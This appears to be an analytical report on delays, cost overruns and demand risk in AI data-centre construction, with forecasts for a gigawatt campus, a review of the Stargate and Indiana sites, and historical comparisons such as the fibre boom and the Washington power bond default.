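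Waiting for the grid has its own risks. Connecting a new data centre in the United States takes more than four years on average, according to Enlit World's *Why AI Data Centres Are Turning to Off-Grid Gas Solutions* (2026). Building Engineer's *Data centre delays* reports that it takes three to eight years in Britain, though half of the industry professionals surveyed expected one or two. The Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises energy regulators, points out that going off grid may avoid this wait without making the data centre itself quicker to build.

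### Why the IT class does not fit

The IT class is an imperfect comparison for an AI data centre because it consists mostly of business software, even though computers account for most of a data centre's cost. In the sample that Flyvbjerg and colleagues published in 2022, all the projects finished between 2002 and 2014, and the largest had an estimated cost of $594 million. A gigawatt campus costs at least 50 times as much.

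The causes of overruns differ too. Software projects usually go over budget because people spend longer than planned writing, adapting and repairing the software. A company buying 100,000 servers knows roughly what each will cost when it places the order. Prices can change between approval and purchase, but that risk is different from the risk of work with no clear end.

IT projects are a poor comparison for a whole data-centre campus, but a plausible one for the stage that begins when the servers arrive. Engineers then have to make chips, cables, cooling and control software work together, and faults can spread between them as they do in large IT systems.

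### Does repetition keep projects on time?

The evidence that repetition reduces cost is stronger than the evidence that it helps projects finish on time. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compares 181 NASA space missions with 22 by SpaceX. It describes NASA's missions as mostly one-off designs, while SpaceX repeatedly flew and improved the same family of rockets.

| | NASA | SpaceX |
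|---|---|---|
| Average cost overrun | 90% (118 missions) | 1.1% (16 missions) |
| Average time from decision or contract to launch | 82 months | 49 months |
| Average schedule overrun | 57% (122 missions) | 40% (15 missions) |
| Missions that finished late | 9 in 10 | All |

SpaceX was much faster, but all of its missions in the schedule data were late. The difference in schedule overruns was not statistically significant. The researchers think Musk sets dates he is unlikely to meet in order to motivate staff and attract customers. A company can therefore build data centres unusually quickly and still miss its announced dates.

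The cost comparison has a serious flaw, which Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge. They measured NASA's overruns from its estimate at the decision to build, and SpaceX's from its contract price with the customer. Many of SpaceX's contracts had fixed prices, so if a rocket cost more to build than expected, SpaceX absorbed the difference and the customer's bill did not change. They answer that SpaceX could not have stayed in business if its prices had been far below its costs, and that NASA checked SpaceX's development spending. SpaceX spent about $390 million to develop its Falcon 9 rocket, and NASA estimated that doing the job itself would have cost $1.7–4.0 billion. This is good evidence that SpaceX was cheaper, but weak evidence about the size of its overruns, since a company can survive a 30 percent overrun on some contracts.

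The study also compares only two organisations. SpaceX repeated its designs, but it also started decades later, had different contracts and mostly flew different kinds of mission, and the data are not enough to separate the effects of these differences.

Occam Edge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* offers a closer comparison, covering 18 off-grid power projects at data centres, gas-export plants and mines. The firm scored each project's standardisation on design reuse, factory-built modules, permits settled in advance, the ability to buy from several suppliers, and standard connections between parts. The most standardised third were about 2 months late on average, compared with about 10 months for the least standardised third.

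With 18 projects, each third contains six. Four of the top six were on time, compared with two of the bottom six. If standardisation made no difference, at least four of the six on-time projects would fall in the top group by chance about 28 percent of the time.

The score is also partly circular, because projects lose points for not being ready for permits, and permit problems themselves cause delays. Projects that got their permits in under a year were 1.4 months late on average, while those that needed more than three years were 15 months late. Permits may therefore account for much of the difference that the firm attributes to standardisation. xAI installed 300 megawatts in four months at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but the site got a low score because xAI went ahead without environmental permits and now faces a lawsuit.

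Some of the best performers were Australian mines, where one operator had built nearly the same plant several times. The one that Occam Edge describes in most detail is 56 megawatts, about a twentieth of the size of a gigawatt campus, and smaller projects usually have less scope for delay. Occam Edge also sells a product, and its summary ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. Permits affect testing and handover less than other stages, so the most useful result may be that this stage took 1.1 months for the most standardised projects and 5.4 months for the least.

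### A forecast for a one-gigawatt campus

Suppose a developer approves a 1 GW campus with its own gas power plant and plans to open it in 24 months. Work on the buildings and the power plant starts at once, and engineers install the computers when both are ready. The planned durations in the table are invented. The average overruns for buildings and IT come from the UK government report, and the average for fossil-fuel power plants comes from Flyvbjerg and Budzier.

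| Part | Planned months (assumed) | Comparison class | Average schedule overrun | Forecast months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | 18 | Buildings | 32% | 24 |
| On-site power | 20 | Fossil-fuel power plants | 36% | 27 |
| Installing and testing computers | 4 | IT projects | 28% | 5 |

The opening date depends on whichever of the first two parts takes longer:

opening = max(buildings, power) + installation

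The plan gives 20 + 4 = 24 months and the forecast 27 + 5 = 32, so the campus opens about eight months late. The buildings stand empty for the three months before the power is ready, and the developer would gain nothing by finishing them sooner.

The next table changes only the reference class for the power supply, which changes the result a good deal. The planned time for power is still 20 months.

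| Comparison for the power supply | Power ready (month) | Campus opens (month) | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms (0% average overrun) | 20 | 29 | 5 |
| Transmission lines (8%) | 22 | 29 | 5 |
| Fossil-fuel power plants (36%) | 27 | 32 | 8 |
| Nuclear plants (65%) | 33 | 38 | 14 |
| British grid connections (3–8 years) | 36–96 | 41–101 | 17–77 |

In the first two rows, the buildings take the longest, so a quicker power supply would not finish the project sooner. The nuclear row represents a complicated power plant of a kind its builders have never built, and is probably too pessimistic an estimate for gas engines. The figures for transmission lines and grid connections differ because of their baselines. The transmission figure is measured from the decision to build a line, but a data-centre developer may first have to wait years for a utility to make that decision. Choosing the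 transmission class because a project needs a power line would therefore miss most of the risk.

These forecasts use averages, so an owner who wants more certainty needs a later date. If the whole campus belongs to the buildings class, the uplift is 5 percent for a 50 percent risk of delay and 68 percent for a 20 percent risk, which puts the opening at month 25 or month 40. For the IT class, the opening is at month 24 or month 38. Reducing the accepted risk from 50 to 20 percent therefore delays the opening date by 14 or 15 months, while switching between the classes changes it by only one or two.

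Allowing for risk one part at a time can also mislead. Suppose the developer schedules enough time for each of the three parts to have an 80 percent chance of finishing on time. If their delays are independent, the chance that all three finish on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The chance is higher if the same problem, such as a shortage of electricians, tends to delay all three together.

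A reference class of data centres would avoid much of this guesswork. Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* reports that, according to Atif Ansar, who co-wrote the NASA study, nine in ten data centres are late and the average delay is 34 percent. That delay would put the opening at month 32, the same as the forecast by parts. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because different assumed durations would have given a different answer. Ansar also co-founded Foresight, which sells software for managing construction schedules, and Telecom Ramblings' *Industry Spotlight* traces the figure to the company's own database. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) reports a share well below his nine in ten, though projects still under way have time to fall behind.

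The cost forecast depends most on which class of project the computers are compared with. Epoch AI's figures are $12 billion for the facility and $26 billion for servers and networks. SemiAnalysis says a power plant for an off-grid site of this size typically costs $5 billion, which brings the total to $43 billion. The project data that Flyvbjerg and colleagues published in 2026 give average overruns of 58 percent for buildings and 18 percent for fossil-fuel power plants. With those overruns, and computers that cost what the developer expected, the campus costs about $51 billion, an overrun of 18 percent. Applying the average IT project overrun of 73 percent to the computers, which treats a hardware purchase as a software project, adds another $19 billion and brings the total to about $70 billion.

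Even the figures for a well-chosen class can change. In 2019, Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the average cost overrun for fossil-fuel power plants at 31 percent, based on 124 projects. The 2026 figure is 18 percent, based on 136. Twelve additional projects cannot explain so large a fall, so the group probably also revised or reclassified some of the older ones. For a campus with its own gas plant, a delay of about a third is a reasonable central forecast, but the evidence does not support a precise date. A campus that still needs a grid connection could be years late even if its builders finish on time.

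## What AI data-centre programmes have delivered so far

Reports that AI data centres are not being built as planned tend to conflate four measures: how many projects never begin, how many open late, how many cost more than their developers first announced, and how much capacity the whole industry opens. Total capacity can grow quickly even while many projects fail. A developer that announces ten campuses, abandons seven before construction and opens three on time has a poor record of starting projects, even though none of them opened late.

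### Projects that never begin

GlobalData, a market research company, lists 583 data-centre projects announced in 2025. According to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), 526 of them, or 90 percent, had not started construction by June 2026. GlobalData's analysts rated only 31 of these as highly likely to go ahead.

The 90 percent figure is less alarming given that an AI data centre typically takes two to three years to permit, power and build. It would be surprising if most projects from 2025 had started by then. Older announcements are a better test, and 387 projects from 2024 and 149 from 2023 had not begun construction either. But the analysts give no totals for those years, so we cannot calculate a failure rate.

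Developers can announce a project at little cost. Latitude Media reports that they often announce several at once and pursue whichever gets permits and power first, so they expect to drop some. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large users, mostly data centres, although the state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) puts "phantom" data-centre demand in Texas at 311 GW. One Texas developer announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 megawatts (MW) to open in 2026. The developer's website has little more than a contact button, and satellite images show no work at the site.

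Few developers announce that they have abandoned a project. The research firm Sightline Climate was tracking 777 large projects in February 2026 and had recorded nine cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In October, iNews24, citing the Financial Times, reported that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused during 2026. This count is a sign of growing trouble, but it is not a cancellation rate because it combines three very different outcomes and covers only the larger projects.

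### How many open late

Atif Ansar estimates that nine in ten data centres are late, by 34 percent on average. He bases this on the records of his own company, Foresight. Fierce Network reports that Foresight refined its models with privileged data from private equity firms that finance data centres, so outsiders cannot check the sample.

Other counts are lower. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) reports that over half of projects faced delays in 2025. Sightline Climate (2026) found that 26 percent of the capacity due in 2025 was late and another 10 percent of projects had pushed back their opening dates.

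The baseline may explain part of the difference. If a developer first promises a campus for 2024, then reschedules it for 2025 and opens it that year, the campus is late against the original schedule but on time against a list drawn up in January 2025.

Sightline's forecast for 2026 has received far more attention than its 2025 count. In February, developers planned to open at least 16 GW worldwide during the year, in about 140 projects. About 5 GW was under construction, and 11 GW had only been announced. Sightline predicted that 30–50 percent of the 16 GW would not open by the end of the year.

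These figures are hard to reconcile. If 30–50 percent of the capacity is late, 8–11 GW opens on time, and 3–6 GW of that has to come from projects that had shown no sign of construction in February. Yet Sightline gives typical construction times of 12–18 months. Either its forecast was too optimistic or some of those projects were further along than it had recorded.

The forecast also changed as others repeated it. TechSpot (2026) applied it to the United States alone and wrote that the projects would be "delayed or canceled". Sightline then renamed itself Currence, as its founders announced in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* (Zou and Taylor). In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported a Currence outlook with the same figures of 777 projects, 16 GW and 30–50 percent. Because Currence is the same company, this outlook is not a second source for the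 forecast.

Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline misses much of the construction. Bloomberg used Sightline's data to report that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the United States in 2026 was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues found from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They also think Sightline's list leans towards well-publicised projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed.

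The analysts' comparison may not be like for like, because Sightline's 5 GW covers only capacity due in 2026 and the hyperscalers' sites may include halls that open later. The analysts add that their forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by about 1 percent in six months for hyperscalers' own buildings in North America, and by less than 5 percent for rented ones. Because these figures compare one forecast with another, they do not show whether the buildings opened.

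SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* comes closer to testing a list against what happened. SynMax, which tracks construction with weekly satellite images, took a September 2025 list of 168 projects, totalling 11 GW, that were due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that opened on time. But projects missing from the list supplied another 5.3 GW, so the total that opened across the market in that period, about 10 GW, was close to the total on the list. (The two parts add up to 10.8 GW, so the 10 GW figure is evidently approximate.)

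The result supports both Sightline's claim that published opening dates are unreliable and SemiAnalysis's claim that the databases miss a great deal of real construction. Satellite tracking also has gaps. In one weekly report, SynMax corrected its record of a small site where its system had failed to detect months of work.

In April 2026, the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that almost 40 percent of American data-centre projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* adds that 60 percent of the projects due in 2027 had not begun construction. OpenAI, Oracle, the developer SB Energy and the cloud company Nebius all told the Financial Times that their projects were on schedule.

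A company's statement about its schedule can mean little. In March 2025, Nebius's building partner in New Jersey promised a first 50 MW phase in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that the phase took ten or eleven months, an overrun of at least 150 percent. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider that very fast for the industry. A company can also meet its current schedule because it has revised the original one.

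Most of the firms that publish these figures sell something related to them.

| Source | Finding | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|
| Ansar (Foresight) | Nine in ten late, by 34% on average | Scheduling software |
| JLL | Over half of projects faced delays in 2025 | Property services, including leasing |
| Sightline (now Currence) | 26% of 2025 capacity late; 30–50% forecast for 2026 | Market data for energy companies and investors |
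| SynMax | Half of the capacity on a September 2025 list missed its date | Satellite monitoring |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 forecast almost unchanged in six months | Data-centre forecasts for investors and technology companies |

After reporting its finding, JLL advises tenants to "lock in long-term capacity sooner than needed". JLL is a leasing agent and would benefit if they did. This does not make the figures wrong, but every count published on this scale comes from an organisation with something to sell.

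### The Oxford–Marex table

*The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) describes a multi-year "delivery gap" between announced and completed data centres. Oxford's Smith School published it in April, but Marex, a financial services company active in commodity markets, funded the research programme and employs Wolf.

Their main evidence is a table in which four markets delivered 38 to 70 percent of what forecasters expected. No row tracks the same projects from forecast to opening.

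| Market | Expected (MW) | Delivered (MW) | Ratio | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Over 3,000 | 1,749 | 58% | Sets construction activity against capacity opened in 2024 |
| Europe's main hubs | 467 | 244 | 52% | Sets a full year's forecast against nine months of openings |
| Europe | 937 | 655 | 70% | Appears to set a 2025 forecast against 2024 openings |
| Asia Pacific | 4,200 | 1,600 | 38% | Sets one firm's yearly average to 2030 against another firm's count for 2024 |

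Correcting the mismatches narrows the gap. If openings in Europe's main hubs had continued at the same pace to December, the ratio would have been about 70 percent. Asia Pacific capacity was forecast to grow from 32 GW to 57 GW over about six years. Growth at a steady percentage rate would add about 3.2 GW in the first year, compared with 4.2 GW if the increase were spread evenly, and the 1.6 GW delivered would be half of the lower figure. Some shortfall probably remains, but its size can't be determined from the table.

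The paper's estimate that half of the projects due in 2026 may face delays comes from Sightline, so it adds no independent evidence. The Oxford Smith School announced the paper under a headline stating that 35–50 percent of planned AI data centres "are behind schedule", which presents a forecast as a finding. The headline's figure differs from Ansar's nine in ten because it comes from Sightline, while Ansar's comes from Foresight.

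### How much capacity has opened

Even so, by Sightline's count, nearly 6 GW of large data centres opened worldwide in 2025, more than in any earlier year. SemiAnalysis forecast 21 GW for the United States alone in 2026. In July, SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026) gave a lower forecast, partly because land clearing had not begun for about 2 GW of the 21 GW. If SynMax is right, a quarter to a third of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected will not open in 2026, but the year's total will still be far above that of 2025. No full count for 2026 exists yet.

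Estimates of what is under construction vary even more. The property firm CBRE counted 5,994 MW in the main North American markets at the end of 2025, down from 6,350 MW a year earlier. Dallas Express (2026) reports that JLL counted more than 35 GW across the continent, 64 percent of it outside the traditional hubs. Much of the construction had moved to places that CBRE doesn't count, so the drop in CBRE's figure doesn't mean that construction fell overall.

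By autumn 2026, warnings of delays and forecasts of capacity were both growing. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) cites Currence figures showing that half of the large projects announced for the year had yet to break ground, though this may repeat the February count. The Week cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may open in the near term. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledged the delays but reported that developers were still starting new projects at a rapid rate. The research group BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data-centre capacity in 2030 by 52 percent, to 118 GW, according to *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*.

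Developers can start more projects than ever, finish a smaller share of them on time, and still open more capacity than the year before.

### Power and equipment

Problems getting electricity cause many of the delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a new grid connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Ansar and colleagues use an American average of more than four years, but that figure comes from a study of connections for new power plants, so it may not apply to data centres.

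Equipment is also scarce. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, took an average of 128 weeks to arrive. Their prices had risen 77 percent since 2019. One component of the largest transformers now takes three to five years to arrive. Developers who want their own power plants face waits of up to seven years for the most efficient gas turbines, so some buy turbines derived from aircraft engines or the kind of engines used in cruise ships.

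A finished data centre provides no computing capacity until it has power. In Santa Clara, California, the developer Stack Infrastructure applied for planning approval in 2021 and completed a building with four floors of data halls. Fortune (2025) reported that the halls were empty, and Stack said its agreement with the local utility included power that would arrive through 2027. A data centre's construction can therefore be complete years before it provides its planned capacity.

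Ansar has given two accounts of the cause. In 2025 he told Fierce Network that the main risk was people's poor estimates, "not power or supply chain", because everyone knows how long the equipment takes. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues call grid connections perhaps the most acute bottleneck. Both can be true, because a three-year wait for a transformer delays a project only if the developer planned for a shorter wait or ordered it late.

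Experience should make a large difference, and some evidence suggests that it does. The hyperscalers order transformers and switchgear while still defining a project, and pay deposits to hold their place in the queue. New developers often have neither the money nor the contacts to do this. First-time developers account for almost half of planned American capacity, according to BloombergNEF, so the hyperscalers' record is probably a poor guide to other developers' projects.

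SynMax found in July that projects under construction were advancing on schedule, and that the delays came before crews cleared the land. Schedule overruns are measured from the decision to build, so a two-year wait for a permit before that decision does not count as one, even though customers get their computers two years late. The records of earlier transport and energy megaprojects may therefore be little help in predicting delays before construction, which matter most here. Labour shortages and local opposition also delay projects before or during construction.

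### Stargate

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion by 2029 on 10 GW of data centres for OpenAI. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe started putting up two buildings in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were operating. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* calls this the fastest construction measured by the firm, which sells reports on data centres that generate their own power.

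The later buildings took longer. Crusoe began the third and fourth in March 2025, and building permits gave March 2026 as the finish date, but they were still not online in June. Part of that gap may be normal, because a permit usually records when construction ends, and installing and testing the computers takes several more months. But Epoch AI allows for this work in its estimates, and its *Changelog* (2026) shows that it had to postpone them too. It had expected 600 MW to be operating at the start of April, but a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was operating on 22 April. Epoch AI then moved its date for 600 MW to late May and its date for the seventh and eighth buildings from July to November.

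The site has since largely caught up. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) put it at 824 MW of power for computers on 1 November, which matches what eight of its buildings would use. That is about 8 percent of the 10 GW target, 22 months after the announcement. The first buildings have had reliability problems. The Information, as cited by Cleanview, reported that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

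In March 2026, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene, and within months Crusoe found another customer, Microsoft, for the capacity. This counts as a reduction of Stargate, but not as a loss of AI data-centre capacity.

The other sites are further behind. The table gives the latest public evidence for each.

| Site | Original plan | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Third and fourth buildings finished by March 2026 | 824 MW operating (November 2026) |
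| Shackelford County, Texas | 1.4 GW, with delivery in the second half of 2026 | No computers running (July 2026); Epoch AI expects the first building in August 2027 and the last in November 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | One building under construction (April 2026); not operating (October 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 1.5 GW together with Milam County by 2027 | Probably no more than 0.3 GW; the town has banned further data centres (April 2026) |
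| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.45 GW, starting in late 2026 | No approved gas pipeline; SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | $7 billion campus | Developer secured finance at $16 billion (April 2026) |
| Britain and Norway | New campuses | Plans halted (by June 2026) |

Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) reports that early April images of the Shackelford site showed six cleared plots, with building work on only one. OpenAI and Oracle responded that everything was on schedule, which is hard to reconcile with the record. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) cites a state filing that gives February 2027 as the end date for construction of the first building, which is after the promised delivery date. By Epoch AI's estimate of when operations will start, the first building will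 be 8 to 13 months late.

SB Energy, which is developing the Milam County site, gave the same assurance. In October, Bryant reported that none of the company's data centres had opened yet.

Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site, has the worst delay, and it had problems with permits as well as the pipeline. In November 2025 the developers applied for permits for two gas-fired power plants, each with expected emissions just below the level that triggers a stricter review. State regulators calculated that the actual emissions could be up to twice as high and extended the review to July 2026. In April the developers withdrew the gas turbines and switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less.

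The fuel cells still needed the pipeline. The state land office had refused a route across its land in March, and in May federal regulators opened a full review that required a search for other routes. The pipeline company told the regulators under oath that no other route was workable. Its contract had set 15 August 2026 as the date for first gas. In June, Oracle was still promising its customer delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate to 2029.

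In September, Oracle sent its partners a force majeure notice, a legal warning that events outside its control may prevent it from meeting a contract. Oracle says publicly that the opening date has not changed. A company sends such a notice to protect itself from the costs of a delay, so the notice is better evidence than the public statement of what Oracle thinks could happen.

Abroad, the partners halted their plans in Britain and Norway. In December 2025, according to MEED, Oracle had delayed several OpenAI data centres from 2027 to 2028. In April 2026, Epoch AI found construction under way across the United States and judged that there was still time to finish the $500 billion programme by 2029. The estimate for the New Mexico site, which accounts for about a quarter of the 10 GW, has since become worse.

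### Costs, and the Michigan campus

The Michigan campus is the most often cited example of cost growth. Its developer, Related Digital, gave a figure of $7 billion when it announced the project in 2025 and $16 billion when it secured finance in April 2026. Tolomia treats the increase as a budget overrun and links it to rising prices for land, labour and equipment. Related Digital did not answer questions about the increase.

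Rising prices cannot explain much of the $9 billion difference. In the industry survey that Tolomia cites, almost half of respondents reported that bids had risen 6 to 15 percent in a year, and another 21 percent reported larger rises. A 15 percent increase on $7 billion is about $1 billion.

It is more likely that the two figures cover different things. Cleanview puts the typical cost of a data centre without its chips at $9–11 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $7 billion buys 0.6–0.8 GW and $16 billion buys 1.5–1.8 GW. The developer may have enlarged the campus, or left part of it out of the first figure. A financing total can also include interest and fees that a construction estimate omits. S&P Global (2026) reports that Michigan regulators approved contracts in March for nearly 1.4 GW of battery storage to help power an Oracle data centre, apparently this one. The utility holds those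 contracts, so the $16 billion may not include their cost.

The increase from $7 billion to $16 billion is not a measured cost overrun, because the first figure was an announcement, the second may turn out to be the approved budget, and there is no final cost yet. Public evidence does not show how much of the $9 billion difference comes from a larger project and how much from a low first estimate, but higher prices for the same project explain at most a small part of it.

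Other figures have the same problem. The average American data centre cost $960 per square foot in the year to November 2025, up from $534 a year earlier. Some of that 80 percent increase reflects a shift to AI buildings, which fit more power and cooling into the same space. Epoch AI applies the same average cost to each site, so its estimates for Abilene, Shackelford and Amazon's Indiana site all come to almost exactly $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power. These estimates show what a typical site of that size would cost and would not reveal an overrun at any of the three.

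One comparison does suggest that Crusoe's data centres cost more than others. Its chief executive told students at Stanford that they cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants. Adding SemiAnalysis's typical figure of $5 billion for an off-grid power plant to Cleanview's cost for the building gives $14–16 billion. The power plants therefore explain only part of the extra cost, and building at record speed may account for some of the rest. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's method of failing and trying again "has definitely not been cheap".

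### Amazon's site in Indiana

Amazon began building a campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, in September 2024, the same month that Crusoe started on its first Abilene buildings. Seven of the 30 buildings planned at New Carlisle were running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). The campus draws its power from the grid. According to Cleanview's satellite analysis, it passed 1 GW in March 2026, about 18 months after construction began. That was about two months later than the January date that Epoch AI, an outside forecaster, had estimated in November 2025.

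Cleanview reports that Indiana had five times the capacity of Abilene at that point. That ratio may be too high, because Abilene's 200 MW covers only the computers. Epoch AI puts the whole site, with cooling and other overheads, at about 300 MW. If the Indiana figure also includes overheads, the ratio is a little over three.

Cleanview concludes that grid power beat jet engines. The grid connection surely helped, since Amazon did not also have to build a power plant. But Amazon had years of experience with large data centres, and Crusoe had never built one. The buildings also differ, because Amazon uses its own Trainium2 chips and, as Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) notes, does without the external cooling plant that most AI sites need. We cannot tell from two campuses which of these differences mattered most.

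The Indiana campus is not finished, although Amazon described it as fully operational in October 2025. Epoch AI put it at 1,037 MW of computing power in October 2026 and expects 1,925 MW in early 2028. In earlier images, Epoch AI found the land for buildings 19 to 32 cleared but still bare. The campus's rank by power capacity is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) places it first, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW, but another Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2 ahead at 1,246 MW.

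Power is also an imperfect measure of what a site delivers. Stargate's first site, in Abilene, reached a gigawatt later than Amazon's site in Indiana. But Epoch AI estimates that by November 2026 Abilene had the computing capacity of about 1,019,000 Nvidia H100s, about a quarter more than Indiana's 818,000. It did this with a fifth less power for its computers, because its Nvidia chips do more work per watt.

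## Demand forecasts, short-lived chips and who bears the losses

A data centre that opens on time and within budget can still lose money if customers pay less to use its computers than the owner expected. Researchers have measured such benefit shortfalls mainly for railways and roads, because governments publish traffic forecasts and later count the traffic. Data-centre owners seldom publish revenue forecasts, so the evidence on AI is less direct.

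### How far traffic forecasts missed

The error in a traffic forecast, like a cost overrun, is the actual figure divided by the forecast, minus one. *Measuring Inaccuracy in Travel Demand Forecasting* (2013) gives the example of Bangkok's $2 billion Skytrain. The forecast was 2.5 times the actual traffic, an error of −60 percent, and the city built a much bigger system than it needed.

Railway forecasts often overestimate demand. According to *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls in Urban Rail and Other Infrastructure* (2013), three quarters of the railways studied carried at least 25 percent fewer passengers than forecast, and a quarter carried at least 70 percent fewer. The paper gives an average shortfall of 39.5 percent, while Flyvbjerg gives 51.4 percent. The difference is probably due to two German lines that beat their forecasts by 158 and 60 percent, since Flyvbjerg's sample has two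 fewer projects. Leaving out these two lines could change the average that much only if the sample had about 27 railways, so the size of the average shortfall is quite uncertain. The direction of the error is clearer, since *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) reports that nine in ten rail forecasts were too high.

Researchers usually count traffic in the first year of operation. Passengers may take several years to change their habits, so some of these railways probably did better later. An AI data centre has less time to recover from a slow start, because its chips lose value while the operator waits for customers.

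### The fibre boom

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies raced to lay long-distance optical fibre, encouraged by optimistic forecasts of internet traffic. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that listed companies in the industry raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. By 2002 their spending had fallen to $49 billion. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed.

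Internet traffic kept growing after the crash, and the fibre became part of the later internet. The investors were right about the technology but paid for too much capacity too early. The size of the excess is disputed. Marciniak cites 2011 research by Hogendorn, who found less duplication after separating cables that companies owned from capacity they leased or swapped with one another.

AI chips don't stay useful for nearly as long as fibre, so an AI crash would leave less of use behind. But many of the telecommunications companies that failed were heavily indebted newcomers, whereas profitable companies are paying for much of the AI buildout. This difference has narrowed as the hyperscalers' spending has caught up with their operating cash flow.

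### The Washington power default

Around 1970, electric utilities in the Pacific Northwest expected consumption to keep growing by 7 percent a year, which would nearly double it in a decade. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983), it grew by 4 percent a year, or 48 percent in a decade. By then the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, was building five nuclear plants.

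The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, describes in its published history how the forecasts went wrong. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the region's hydropower, prepared forecasts for many small utilities. The utilities sent these to an industry committee, which added them up and reported the total to Bonneville. Much of the total therefore came from Bonneville's own forecasts, although it looked like the judgement of many utilities.

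The forecasters also assumed that higher prices would not reduce electricity use. The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982, and the average retail price of electricity in the region nearly doubled between 1979 and 1983. Customers cut back, so the cost overruns reduced the electricity sales that were supposed to pay for the plants.

Seattle's city council turned down a 10 percent share in the last two plants after an independent study in 1976 concluded that the city could meet most of its future needs by saving electricity. The month the council voted, 88 other utilities signed "take-or-pay" contracts, which required them to pay for the plants even if nobody finished building them. The Supply System had told them that the two plants would cost $2.4 billion, and one month later it raised the estimate by $540 million. It was also borrowing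 to pay the interest on earlier loans, and by March 1981 these payments took 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed.

The Supply System abandoned both plants in January 1982. In June 1983, Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal authority to sign the contracts. Financial History (2022) explains that the contracts required the utilities to guarantee bonds for a plant they did not own, rather than to buy electricity. That August, the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. The bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

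The ruling spared electricity customers a large bill. OPALCO, a small cooperative, would have owed $45 million over 30 years and had to raise its rates by 60 percent, according to its *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle*.

Lenders to the first three plants did much better, even though only one of those plants was ever finished, because Bonneville had guaranteed their bonds and the courts upheld the guarantee. Bonneville's customers paid $87 million in 2020 alone for the two that were never finished, and they will not pay off the debt until 2044. All five plants relied on the same bad forecasts, but lenders bore most of the loss on the last two and electricity customers bore it on the first three.

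### Is AI capacity outrunning demand?

In late 2026, revenue and prices both pointed to a shortage of computing capacity. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. OpenAI's was close to $70 billion by the end of September (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), and Anthropic's reached $81 billion a month later. The total is about $150 billion, although the two companies may calculate their figures differently.

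Rental prices for chips were also high.

| Chip | Date (2026) | Price per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Early August | $2.69 | Ornn, a trading platform |
| H100 | 7 September | $3.28 | Ornn |
| H100 | Mid-October | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |
| H100 | 12–18 October | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| B200 | 7 September | $6.75 | Ornn |
| B200 | 28 November | $9.52 | Implied price |

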